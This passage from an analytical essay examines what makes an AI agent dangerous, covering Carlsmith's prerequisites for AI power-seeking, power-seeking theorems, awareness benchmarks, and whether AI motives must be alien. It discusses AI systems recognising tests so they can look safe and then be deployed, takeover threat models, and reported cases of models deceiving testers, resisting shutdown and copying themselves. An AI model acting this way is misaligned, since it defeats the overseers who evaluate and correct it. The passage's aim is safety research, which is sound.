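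To be strategically aware in Carlsmith's sense, a system must use the knowledge it draws on to answer the questions when it makes plans too. Suppose a warehouse system has two parts. One is a language model that talks to staff and can write a good essay on why computing power is useful. The other plans how to arrange the shelves, using a model that contains only boxes, shelves and forklifts, so none of its plans will involve gaining computing power. The system isn't strategically aware, but an examiner who only asked it questions would conclude that it was.

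Situational awareness, a system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, differs from strategic awareness. A chatbot might know which company trained it and recognise that the present conversation is a test, yet know little about what anyone could do with a billion dollars. A military planning system might understand how control of ports and power stations would affect a war without knowing that it is a program somebody could switch off. The two kinds of knowledge overlap in Carlsmith's second question, since a system can't work out what would follow from resisting shutdown unless it knows that people can shut it down.

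They also support different premises of his argument. Strategic awareness helps explain why a deployed system would seek power (premise 4), while situational awareness helps explain how a power-seeking system could look attractive enough to deploy (premise 3), because a system that can recognise a test can behave well until the test is over. A strategically aware system that could not tell tests from real use would be more likely to seek power in the laboratory, where its developers could see it.

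### Three prerequisites

In two later essays, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) and *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith replaced the two conditions with a longer list. He had come to think that people, including himself, often left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague. It is not enough for some part of a system's motivation to give it *some* reason to want power.

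In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith uses "going rogue" to mean seeking power in problematic and unintended ways, and he groups the conditions for it into three sets.

The agency prerequisites describe how the system decides. It must be able to plan, and planning must drive its behaviour in the given case. It must be coherent enough to carry a plan through, unlike a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and soon stops. Its search must also include some plan that involves going rogue. This last condition depends on strategic and situational awareness, but a system could have both and still never consider such a plan. Carlsmith distinguishes two reasons why. The system might be like most employees, who never think of embezzling and would reject the idea at once if they did. Or it might be like a sociopath who fails to notice that robbing an elderly neighbour would be easy and profitable. Relying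 on the second reason is riskier, because a more intelligent system is less likely to keep missing the opportunity.

To meet the motivation prerequisites, a system must be motivated at least partly by causing outcomes in the world, and it must care about outcomes far enough ahead for it to gain power and then use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might in principle benefit from extra computing power, but it may not have time to hack into anything to get it. The 2021 definition had no such time requirement. Carlsmith does not name a minimum, because the time needed depends on how fast the system can gain power and use it, but he generally imagines dangerous agents as having objectives that reach more than about a month ahead.

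The incentive prerequisites require that going rogue be the system's best option overall, judged by its own motivations. The 2021 definition was vaguest on this point. It described a system that could see the uses of power but did not say how those uses had to compare with everything else the system cared about. Carlsmith says he had such comparisons in mind when he wrote the report, but accepts that the report neglected them.

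He compares the best rogue option with the best alternative by means of four attitudes and a probability. *Satisfaction* is how good the system finds the best non-rogue option. *Ambition* is how much it values the power it would end up with. *Inhibition* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way. *Failure aversion* is how much it dislikes trying and failing. The probability is its estimate of success. Carlsmith does not assume that a system would calculate strictly, but a simple formula shows how the parts interact. The system goes rogue if

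$$p(A - I) - (1 - p)F > S$$

where *p* is the probability of success, *A* is ambition, *I* is inhibition, *F* is failure aversion and *S* is satisfaction.

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to lie and steal, then live abroad under a false name. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she values her present life at 10, life as a rich fugitive at 40, and failure at −30, and that she subtracts 15 from the value of success because she would have to lie and steal. The theft is then worth 0.5 × (40 − 15) − 0.5 × 30 = −2.5, which is less than 10, so she doesn't steal. She would steal if she thought her chance of success was above about 73%. If she could get the money without lying or stealing, she would take it if she thought her chance was above about 57%. If she did have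 to lie and steal, but loved her job and valued her present life at 30, she would not steal even if she were certain to succeed.

The person has the same intelligence and understanding of money in all of these cases, but is a thief in some and a loyal employee in others. A definition that mentions only capability, planning and awareness puts the thief and the loyal employee in one class.

Carlsmith argues that older writing on AI risk could ignore these details because it assumed a machine with a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for technological and other advantages great enough to achieve complete world domination. Carlsmith means something slightly stronger, a system that can take over very easily and in many different ways. Such a system can disregard the risk of failure because it will almost certainly succeed. Its inhibitions also matter less, because it can probably find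 a way to take over that does not trigger them. A rule against lying, for example, might not cover every kind of deception. Even a slight preference for a world it controls is then enough to motivate a takeover.

Bostrom's story of an AI system tasked with making at least one paperclip depends on this assumption. The system takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith points out that the plan would look much less appealing if the attempt carried even a 1% chance of getting the system shut down and its paperclip destroyed.

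A reader commenting on the 2024 essay adds that a system that wants paperclips could sell its labour and buy them lawfully, and that as takeover becomes easier, its advantage over trade may also shrink. Another commenter disagrees about *S* in the formula, doubting that AI systems would see much value in the peaceful alternatives, because their values would hardly overlap with ours.

Carlsmith thinks that current AI agents already meet several of the agency and motivation prerequisites, at least weakly, and that developers will build agents that meet most of the rest because customers want systems that can run a project. He is less sure about patience, because many useful tasks are short and companies have little commercial reason to build a system that cares about the unlimited future. But a request to grow a firm over five years does require a fairly long view. He says the argument about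 the incentive prerequisites is much less clear, even for superintelligent agents.

Carlsmith (2025) defines dangerous agents as systems that meet the agency and motivation prerequisites, and leaves incentives out. That seems right for a definition, because incentives depend on a system's options as well as its motives. If the definition included them, a system could become or stop being a dangerous agent whenever its operators changed a password. Including them would also make the definition nearly circular.

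### Do the theorems show that machines would seek power?

Thorstad objects that even if power is useful for many goals, it does not follow that agents would pursue it to the point of catastrophe. A possible reply draws on attempts by mathematicians and computer scientists to prove that most agents would seek power. Thorstad argues that even the leading theorems do not establish the form of instrumental convergence that Carlsmith's argument needs, in which a wide range of intelligent agents would probably seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded.

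He concentrates on a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They picture an agent that moves between states of the world, each of which gives it some reward, and they define the power of being in a state as

$$\text{Power}_c(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{R \sim c}\left[V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

- *s* is the agent's current state.
- *R* gives the reward for each state. Since nobody knows which rewards the agent cares about, *c* assigns a probability to each possible *R*, and the symbol 𝔼 means the average over them.
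- *V\** is the total reward the agent would collect from *s* onwards if it acted as well as possible.
- *γ* (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, is the discount rate. The closer it is to 1, the more the agent cares about later rewards.
- Subtracting *R(s)* removes the reward for the current state, because power concerns the future. The fraction at the front keeps the result finite when *γ* is close to 1.

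Suppose an agent can either be switched off, which leaves it in a single state permanently, or enter a room with three states and stay in whichever it likes best. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Being switched off has a power of 0.5, the average reward of one state, while being in the room has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three rewards. The off state is the best of the four only a quarter of the time, so three out of four agents would avoid being switched off.

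Turner and colleagues prove a more general result that doesn't assume any particular probabilities. They consider the ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, and show that at least as many shuffles favour the option that leads to more states as favour the one that leads to fewer. They then conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

One of the three difficulties Thorstad raises is that the theorem supports a different premise. If an agent already had goals that required disempowering humanity, the theorem would help explain why it would resist being switched off, but it does not show that agents will have such goals. An agent that wants to save the whales also has more power, in the formula's sense, when it has more options.

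Another difficulty is that the threat may have an easy fix. Thorstad replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states and the room still has three, the best of the twelve lies in Dreamland three times out of four, and by Turner's reasoning most agents would choose to go there. If that reasoning is correct, engineers can make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. But a clever agent might see that one way of counting sheep is much like another. In that case, we can't predict what agents will do by counting states, and the original conclusion about shutdown loses its support.

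The last difficulty is that the shuffles may have little to do with any actual agent. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values of these four actions favour a crime, but that does not make a decently brought-up person likely to commit one. Similarly, if developers train a system to care about people, even imperfectly, the number of other values it might have had is poor evidence about what it will do.

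*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), an earlier version of the argument, applies similar objections to a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent moves resources between regions of the universe. The agent takes resources from any region it is indifferent to, and also from regions it cares about if the resources do enough good elsewhere. Thorstad replies that no theorem is needed to show that agents exploit what they are indifferent to, since he grinds coffee beans every morning because he does not care about their welfare. The designers set the weight that the agent gives to the region where humans live, and the model provides no reason to expect them to set it low. Thorstad also objects that such models treat agents as clever enough to overthrow humanity but too simple-minded to understand why they should not.

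*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends part of what Thorstad attacks. Tarsney models an agent that maximises expected utility and whose goals are random as far as anyone can tell. If one option leaves open everything that another does, and more, the agent will choose it at least as often as the other. So survival and free information are usually worth having. But most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, and Tarsney proves that in those cases no ranking of options by power can always predict which one the agent will prefer.

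His proof uses a pair of options that works for three or more outcomes. With four outcomes, the first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half and leaves each of the others with a chance of a sixth. An agent that wants only to avoid one disaster should take the first option, which guarantees a good outcome, while the second gives it a five-in-six chance of one. An agent that wants only one particular outcome should take the second, which gives it a half chance rather than a third. Which option confers more power therefore depends on what the agent wants.

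Tarsney makes an exception for near-absolute power, which is the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. This would tempt most agents of this kind, unless their prospects were already very good or seeking power required them to give up a great deal. He thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting the behaviour of future AI systems if they exist in a world of many competing powers, as people do now.

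These terms correspond to Carlsmith's incentive prerequisites. Good prospects correspond to high satisfaction, costs to inhibition and failure aversion, and near-absolute power to what a system with a decisive strategic advantage could expect. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank also fits these prerequisites. His objection exposes a missing step in Carlsmith's 2021 argument. In 2025, Carlsmith makes that step a separate condition and does not claim that it will usually hold, so he and Thorstad are now fairly close on systems that face a real risk of failure.

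Carlsmith and Thorstad still differ over systems that could take over easily. Carlsmith suggests that such a system could get around its inhibitions. But Thorstad's reasons for not robbing the bank include concern for other people as well as respect for rules. An agent that regarded human disempowerment as terrible would object to it however gently it was achieved. Its ambition, in Carlsmith's sense, would be negative. Carlsmith allows for this possibility in a note. In the 2024 essay, he also calls it an open empirical question whether developers can shape motives strongly enough to avoid the bad ones.

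Thorstad asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence against the fear that a machine will take a badly worded instruction too literally. It is much weaker evidence about motives, for the same reason that a written business plan is weak evidence of planning. The model answered a hypothetical question well, but the agency prerequisites concern what drives a system's behaviour when it is carrying out a task of its own.

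Thorstad also holds the theorems to a higher standard than Carlsmith's premise 4 needs, since that premise requires only that some deployed systems seek power. Tarsney notes that a 50% chance of such tendencies in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Premise 3, which concerns the difficulty of alignment, is more vulnerable. One common reason for believing that alignment is so difficult is that almost any useful goal makes power worth seeking. If the theorems do not support that reason, the case for premise 3 has to come from evidence about how training shapes real systems.

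### Measuring awareness

Several benchmarks test what AI systems know about themselves and their circumstances. In 2024 Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, which has more than 13,000 questions. Some ask a model to recognise text it wrote or predict its own behaviour, and others ask it to tell whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use. All 16 models tested did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, fell far short of humans on some tasks. Those scores are now out of date. The questions also leave out most of strategic awareness. They don't test whether a model knows what it could do with more computing power, or whether it uses such knowledge in its plans.

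Evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, is the part of situational awareness that could help a dangerous system look safe enough to deploy. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported that the rate at which a model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during an OpenAI training run. These figures may understate how often the model recognised a test, since a model can notice one without writing it down, and part of the rise could come from the model mentioning tests more often without recognising more of them. In either case, the figures show a system forming a view about its situation, but they do not show that it understands power.

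The benchmark *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures evaluation awareness, the ability to detect tests, in the most advanced language models. Even a perfect score would not answer either of Carlsmith's questions.

*AwarenessBench* (2026) is broader, testing 18 models and three groups of people on 15 cognitive functions in four dimensions of awareness. The models tended to lag behind humans in self-awareness and in metacognition, which is thinking about one's own thinking, and some functions in these dimensions did not improve in step with overall awareness. The human groups were fairly small, so the comparison with people is less secure than the finding that functions improved unevenly. This unevenness is a reason not to use a general awareness score as a substitute for strategic awareness. If self-knowledge does not reliably rise with the total score, there is little reason to assume that knowledge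 of power does. A system could be weak at describing its own thinking but good at judging what a larger budget would allow it to do.

To test for strategic awareness directly, examiners could first put Carlsmith's two questions to a system and compare its answers with those of well-informed people. They would then need to check whether the same knowledge guides its plans, for example by giving it a long task in which it could take extra computing power without permission. The extra power would help in some versions of the task and be useless in others. A system that took it only when it helped, including in situations unlike any in its training, would probably be acting on an understanding of what the power was for. A system that never took it would be harder to interpret. It might lack that understanding, or have it but be inhibited from taking what it was not given. If it had recognised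 the test, it might also be waiting for a better opportunity.

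## Whether the system's motives must be alien

Carlsmith's three conditions don't specify what a system wants. A machine that was superb at hacking, made plans and understood power might want to be admired, as many people do, or it might want something no person has ever wanted. Many writers picture dangerous AI as an alien mind, and some argue that it would be deadly because its motives were strange. If the definition required alien motives, showing that a system had human-like motives would be enough to exclude it from the dangerous class.

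### Four meanings of "alien"

People who call an AI system alien may mean at least four things:

- Non-human origin: engineers trained it, and nobody gave birth to it or brought it up.
- Unfamiliar thinking: it reaches its conclusions by different routes from people.
- Alien motives: it wants things that no human wants.
- Opacity: people cannot work out what it wants or predict what it will do.

These properties often occur separately, so evidence that a system thinks differently from us is not by itself evidence that it has different goals. A chess program thinks in an unfamiliar way, but any club player understands its objective. A good poker player is hard to read but has human motives. A machine programmed only to count grains of sand would have an alien motive that everybody knew about. *General artificial intelligences will be aliens*, a blog post, quotes a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*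 that separates two of the meanings. Bostrom predicts that AI systems will have very different cognitive architectures from ours, and adds that their goals could also diverge radically.

An argument about risk can do without all four. Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) presents what he calls the "second species" argument. Intelligence lets humans coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, which is why they control the world more than any other species does. If AI systems became better at this and did not want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo defends four claims, and says there is a significant chance that all of them will come true unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it:

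1. People will build AI systems that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with ours, meaning that they aim at outcomes we would find undesirable and that trade off against our own goals.
4. The systems will gain control of humanity's future.

Only claim 3 concerns what the systems want, and it does not say that their goals must be strange. Ngo expects misaligned goals because human desires are complex and nuanced and the existing tools for shaping an AI system's goals are inadequate. A system that wanted to rule the world because it enjoyed being obeyed would satisfy claim 3, even though many humans have wanted the same thing. The species comparison is about power, though the word "species" may suggest incomprehensible motives. Chimpanzees, for example, have lost forests to people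 who wanted farmland to grow food, which chimpanzees also want.

The four properties still affect how easy such an argument is to defend. Opacity matters most for Carlsmith's premise 3, which says that dangerous systems will look attractive enough to deploy. If developers could read a system's motives, they would have a good chance of noticing dangerous ones before deploying it. Unfamiliar thinking matters mainly because it makes a system more opaque. A non-human origin is at most a reason to suspect that a system has the other three properties.

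Alien motives matter for premise 6, which says that the disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. Some people would doubt that the future had lost its value if the machines that took over loved music, friendship and justice, but they could hardly doubt it if the machines cared only about sand. However, a permanent tyranny with wholly human motives would also be a catastrophe, so premise 6 requires the motives to be bad, but not necessarily alien.

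### Reasons to expect alien motives

One argument starts from the number of minds that could exist. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) asks readers to imagine a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form a small and fairly tight cluster. Even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours in this space, because their brains were nearly identical in structure, however different their personalities seem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, also argues that humans occupy a tiny corner of the space of minds. He illustrates how easily people forget this with old science fiction magazine covers that show a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist apparently assumed that a giant insect would find a human woman attractive.

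Bostrom thinks that an AI system could have motives much less human than those of a creature from another planet. The creature would presumably have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury, predators or its offspring. If it belonged to a social species, it might also be loyal to its group and resent freeloaders. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or to calculate the digits of pi for ever.

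Greater intelligence would not necessarily correct such a goal. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve an end. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit regards this preference as irrational, but the man could still be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

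The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people will build. Bostrom added that an AI system with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That was a reasonable guess in 2012, when many people imagined that programmers would write the goal. Developers of language models instead train them on enormous amounts of human writing, and it is no longer obvious that a system whose only goal is counting sand would be easier to make.

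Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* makes a related reply to the picture of mind space. Pope expects real AI systems, like humans, to occupy only a small part of that space. Real-world data usually fills only a small part of the space of conceivable data, and he thinks machine learning uses processes fairly similar to human learning, on material that humans wrote. His reply resembles Thorstad's objection to counting the ways of shuffling an agent's rewards. Unless developers choose at random, the number of strange minds that could exist is weak evidence about what the next one will be like. The part of mind space Pope describes could still contain many dangerous minds, since it includes the minds of all human tyrants.

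### A tangle of strange drives

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), derive alien motives from the way developers train AI. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), summarises their argument roughly as follows:

1. Anything like current techniques will produce AI systems with a complex tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to well-rewarded behaviour in training.
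2. What such a system wants most is a world that humans would consider basically worthless.
3. A superintelligent system with such drives will be able to take over the world and reshape it to suit them.
4. So if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, it will do exactly that.

*Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to ...?*, a page of the book's online supplement, defends the starting point with the example of an AI system trained to paint a barn red. The system may not care about red barns. It may have come to like moving its arm in smooth, regular patterns, seeing bright colours, or getting approving looks from the owner, and it most likely has many such preferences. These all lead to the same behaviour while there is a barn to paint, but would lead to different behaviour in a system with more options. For example, a system that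 liked approving looks might find a quicker way to get them than painting.

The example shows that good behaviour in training is compatible with many motives, but it doesn't show that the system's motive will be alien, since wanting approval is a very human motive.

*Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another page of the supplement, lists odd behaviour as evidence that current systems are psychologically alien. When several language models talk to each other, their conversations can turn into extremely strange gibberish. GPT-5 writes terrible prose that other models rate as delightful. Models invent falsehoods that look like the answers users expect, and some have described feeling hungry or taking a holiday with an ex-wife.

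The prose example is good evidence of unfamiliar thinking, since the models share a taste that people don't have. The ex-wife story is weaker evidence of alien motives. It is bizarre because a machine told it, but the sentence itself is ordinary human writing, the kind that is common in the training data. None of the examples shows a system pursuing a strange goal over a long period, which the argument requires.

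### What models learn from human text

Carlsmith doubts the first step of the argument, though he does not reject it. Developers begin by training a model to predict a vast amount of human writing, so it has to learn early what people mean by "helpful", "harmless" and "honest". These concepts are available when later training shapes its motives. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare AI training to natural selection, which favored humans who passed on their genes but left them with other desires. Carlsmith points out that natural selection could not have given our ancestors the goal of genetic fitness directly, because humans had no such concept until quite recently.

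A model can understand honesty without caring about it, just as a fraudster can. Carlsmith accepts this and claims only that learning human concepts early makes them more likely to structure the model's motives. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training on human data makes human concepts more prominent in a model's thinking. But in *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care ...?*, they argue that the odds of an AI caring remain hopeless even though human data improves them astronomically. In their view, an AI that learns many human words does not then aim at our favourite ones in exactly the sense we intend. They give the example of a model that seems to put effort into keeping psychotic users psychotic.

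Part of this disagreement is about how precise a system's concept of kindness has to be. A system might learn a rough version from human text, but that would not help much if only one precise concept were good enough.

Carlsmith complains that some worried observers treat every case of strange behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but do not treat the many cases of good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. The usual example of strange behaviour is Sydney, Bing's early chatbot. He thinks that simple training methods have produced fairly human-like, well-behaved assistants, and that their good behaviour carries over reasonably well to situations somewhat unlike those in training. It is fair to count both kinds of behaviour as evidence, but good behaviour is less reassuring in a system able to deceive its testers, because such a system could behave just as well while it was weak.

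Learning from people can also give a system dangerous habits. Human writing is full of characters and real people who value their own survival, pursue power and scheme over many years. A language model learns these patterns and can act on them when the context prompts it. Eric Drexler's *The Resource Frame* (2026) calls this the mimicry channel. Drexler thinks such habits would be easier to change than an animal's survival drives, because they depend on context. But they weaken any assumption that a more human-like system is safer.

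### Alien and obedient

Carlsmith, who wrote his essay shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic, argues that disaster would not follow even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the drives will be strange. He sees their argument as a version of an older one, in which an AI system's values must be exactly right because extreme optimisation magnifies any flaw. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that a system that cares about long-term outcomes and pursues them extremely hard would create a world people found worthless if its values were even slightly wrong.

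But this applies equally to slightly flawed human values. In a system of this kind, alien motives are only one of many fatal defects.

Carlsmith uses Yudkowsky's distinction between a "sovereign" AI, whose values are so perfect that people could let it optimise the whole future without ever correcting it, and a "corrigible" AI, which has imperfect values but follows instructions and does not go rogue. Even a sovereign AI would take over the world, since it could do more good by being in charge. Carlsmith does not think anyone should be trying to build one. He would rather have AI systems that do not take over at all, and he thinks this aim leaves more room for error.

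The extra room comes from the difference between judging outcomes and judging actions. An agent that wants there to be as few lies as possible would tell one lie today to prevent five tomorrow. A person who is honest in the ordinary sense would refuse to tell that lie, even if refusing would predictably lead to five lies later. Carlsmith wants AI systems to treat instructions the same way, following them now even if that means they will be shut down and never obey again.

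Such a system might have a very odd concept of disobedience, but it only needs to refuse the dangerous options it actually meets. Carlsmith compares it to an image classifier. An engineer can alter a picture so that the classifier makes a mistake no human would make, which shows that it does not process images as people do. The classifier may still be reliable enough for practical use, including on pictures unlike those in its training data.

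The inequality for going rogue in the previous section shows how this could work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system wants to cover the planet with a certain spiral pattern, and values the power to do so at 40 and its present situation at 10. If its aversion to disobeying subtracts 50 from the value of success, it will not rebel even if it is certain to win, since 40 − 50 is less than 10. The result would be the same if it valued the power at 40 because it wanted to be rich. In this formula, whether a system goes rogue depends on how strong its motives are, not on how closely they resemble ours.

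Critics worry about the "nearest unblocked neighbour", a harmful plan that resembles a forbidden one but that the system does not recognise as forbidden. If the spiral-lover found a way of taking over to which its aversion was only 5, gave itself a 90% chance of success, and valued failure at −30, rebellion would be worth 0.9 × 35 − 0.1 × 30 = 28.5. That is well above 10, so it would rebel. A system with more routes to power is more likely to find such a plan. Carlsmith takes this problem seriously, so he wants developers to restrict a system's opportunities as well as its motives. He adds that the problem would also affect a machine that conformed closely to human ideals of virtue.

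Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system with a huge mix of preferences will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy, so it will always have some use for more matter and energy. Carlsmith answers that a system could be alien without having many motives, for example if it cared only about some peculiar version of reward. He adds that a slight wish for more would lead to a takeover only if the system had something close to a decisive strategic advantage, which he thinks nobody should assume, especially of AI at intermediate levels of ability.

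Yudkowsky has also argued that powerful agents will come to act as if they were maximising one consistent measure of value, because an agent that does not can lose out for no benefit. It might, for instance, pay for a series of swaps and end up with what it had at the start. If this is right, a refusal to lie would look like a flaw that a more capable system would outgrow. Carlsmith answers that someone who refuses to lie can have consistent preferences each time she chooses. Even if refusing puts her at a disadvantage, the disadvantage may be small, since charisma and energy matter far more to a person's success than immunity to contrived sequences of trades.

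The comparison with image classifiers has a weakness, which two speakers debate in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, an imagined dialogue. One says that an image generator can do a commissioned artist's job without working like a human artist on the inside, so perhaps a model could learn to be a good person or an obedient servant in the same way. The other, Doomimir, answers that messier tasks lack the unique solution that modular arithmetic has. Someone who commissions a picture can look at it and ask for another, but after a system's first real chance to seize power, there might be nobody able to ask for a second attempt.

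Alien motives worry Carlsmith mostly because they make it harder for people to predict how a system will apply its rules in a new situation. He also says that if machines are smarter than humans and have strange drives, relying on them to turn down opportunities for power is "extremely dangerous".

### Is a goal-driven agent a projection?

Drexler thinks people debating AI are usually too quick to imagine it as a creature. Every intelligent being we know of evolved, so we expect an intelligent machine to be a single agent that pursues its own goals, tries to survive and resents its limits. He calls this the creature frame. In his view, the hostile alien of many AI stories is too familiar, because its author has given it an animal's instincts.

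Drexler argues that evolution and machine learning select different things. Evolution selects whole organisms, and those that die before reproducing pass nothing on. Machine learning selects numerical settings, model designs and training methods for how well they perform a task, and an individual system's survival is not part of the training objective. Drexler compares this to breeding cattle to be docile and productive, which makes them worse at living in the wild. He concludes that machine learning by default produces systems that apply their intelligence when given a task or role and have no goals of their own between tasks.

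He also objects that many writers apply instrumental convergence to any sufficiently intelligent machine, even one that reasons about goals without acting on them. The objection applies to people who infer danger from intelligence alone, but much less to Carlsmith, whose definition already requires agentic planning.

Bostrom says that an AI system might try to stay in existence even if it had no animal instincts and placed no value on its own survival, because continuing to exist would let it do more for its goal. He also imagines software agents that copy themselves, swap memories and change their personalities, so that counting goals would make more sense than counting individuals. Such a population would be very alien, but it could still compete with people for resources.

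Drexler says the burden of proof is unequal. His opponents must show that every sufficiently capable AI system becomes a dangerous agent, while he needs only to show that some designs avoid this. That is true if the question is whether dangerous agents are inevitable. A forecast depends more on whether anybody will build one, and Drexler grants that people could do so deliberately and that some ways of using AI might produce one by accident. He also expects serious harm from systems that are not such agents, and worries particularly about AI that becomes extremely good at giving people what they appear to want, as social media feeds already do, at the expense of their judgement and values.

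### Evidence from current models

Some recent experiments bear on how human-like the motives of language models are. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, the model sometimes chose leading Nazis. Control models trained on the same sort of insecure code did not become broadly misaligned when the user in the examples had asked for it for a security class.

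The control suggests that the apparent intention behind the code made the difference. A natural explanation is that the model had learned to play a malicious character and was filling in the rest of the personality. That pattern is human-like, since Nazi sympathies are connected to insecure code only through a human idea of villainy. In other ways the behaviour is not human, since a person who turned to evil would not usually be evil in one conversation out of five and pleasant in the others.

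In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI broke the internal activity of such models into thousands of separate patterns and compared these before and after the harmful training. One pattern, which they called a "toxic persona", had the strongest influence on the misaligned behaviour. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour. This fits Drexler's claim that a model's borrowed human habits can be easier to change than an animal's drives.

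These results support the view that human concepts shape how models behave, for better and for worse. They are much weaker evidence about what a model would want if it had real power. Both experiments mainly examined short answers, and giving an answer about ruling the world is different from trying to rule it. The researchers also induced the bad behaviour on purpose. The selection of evidence is another problem, which Carlsmith raises about interpretability research in general. People are more likely to notice and report the internal patterns they can name, so a model with a recognisable "toxic persona" could also contain many patterns that no one has a word for.

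Some of what models write is hard to reconcile with a human-like mind. In Apollo Research and OpenAI's tests for deception, one model's private reasoning repeated phrases about "illusions" and "marinade" that mean nothing to an ordinary reader, while it considered whether to give a false answer. Carlsmith says the transcripts give him a creepy sense of a "strange, alien mind", but regards their interpretation as an open question. The strange words could be a private shorthand that developed because training didn't reward readable reasoning. In that case, they would be evidence that the model's thinking is opaque and unfamiliar, but the motive behind them could still be a familiar human one, passing a test.

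Models' misbehaviour in experiments gives more direct evidence about their motives. In several experiments, models have deceived people, resisted shutdown or tried to copy themselves to other computers. As of November 2025, Carlsmith thought that they mostly did so for reasons people could understand. Some were trying to be helpful, prevent harm or finish the task, some had slipped into a different persona, and some may have come to value survival or power for its own sake. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue for a goal that seemed truly alien, but he warned that this could change quickly. If he is right, most of the misbehaviour researchers have observed would fall outside a definition that required alien motives.

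### An emulated ruler and a vain machine

Two imaginary systems show what such a definition would miss. The first is an emulation, a detailed simulation of a particular person's brain. Suppose the person is an ambitious politician, and the emulation can copy itself and thinks a thousand times faster than the original. Bostrom says an emulation might inherit its human template's motives and keep some even after becoming superintelligent, although the emulation process or later enhancement could corrupt them. If the motives survived intact, observers would understand them about as well as any politician's. The emulation could also hack, plan and recognise the uses of power better than anyone alive.

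It is uncertain whether human decency would survive such a change. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes considers the closely related question of what would happen if engineers gave a powerful AI system something like human social instincts. He presents it as an argument between an imagined pessimist and an imagined optimist. The pessimist says that people behave well partly because they might get caught. Byrnes thinks he is more honest than most people, but when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could make plans in which nobody would ever catch it.

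The optimist answers that people also act out of pride in their own virtues. Some try to live up to the standards of Jesus, or even of a cartoon character, whose approval they can't win by brainwashing. The optimist offers Lee Kuan Yew as an example of a person whom power did not ruin. He had great power in Singapore for thirty years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. But Lee's power was not absolute, as Byrnes says, and no human has ever had as much power as the emulation would have. If only systems with alien motives counted as dangerous, the emulation would be safe by definition, even though it is uncertain whether power would corrupt it.

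The other case is a highly capable AI system with human vices. Byrnes would leave some human traits out of any such system, including bloodlust, status-seeking, pleasure in an enemy's suffering and the urge to pick fights. Suppose a developer failed to leave them out, or the system picked up vanity from human writing, and it wanted people to admire it, which is one of the most common human wishes. With enough power, it could brainwash everyone into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could feel more adoration than any human ever has. Even kindness could go wrong. Byrnes thinks that a system with sympathy but no respect for people's own preferences might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin.

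Each of these futures begins with a familiar motive but ends up as strange as a planet covered in spirals. People do not normally pursue admiration or sympathy to such lengths, partly because they can't and partly because other motives hold them back. A machine might have the ability and lack the other motives. Testers who looked only for bizarre goals would probably pass the vain system, because its wish for approval would make it charming, eager to please and easy to understand as long as it depended on people's good opinion.

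## Whether tools belong in the class

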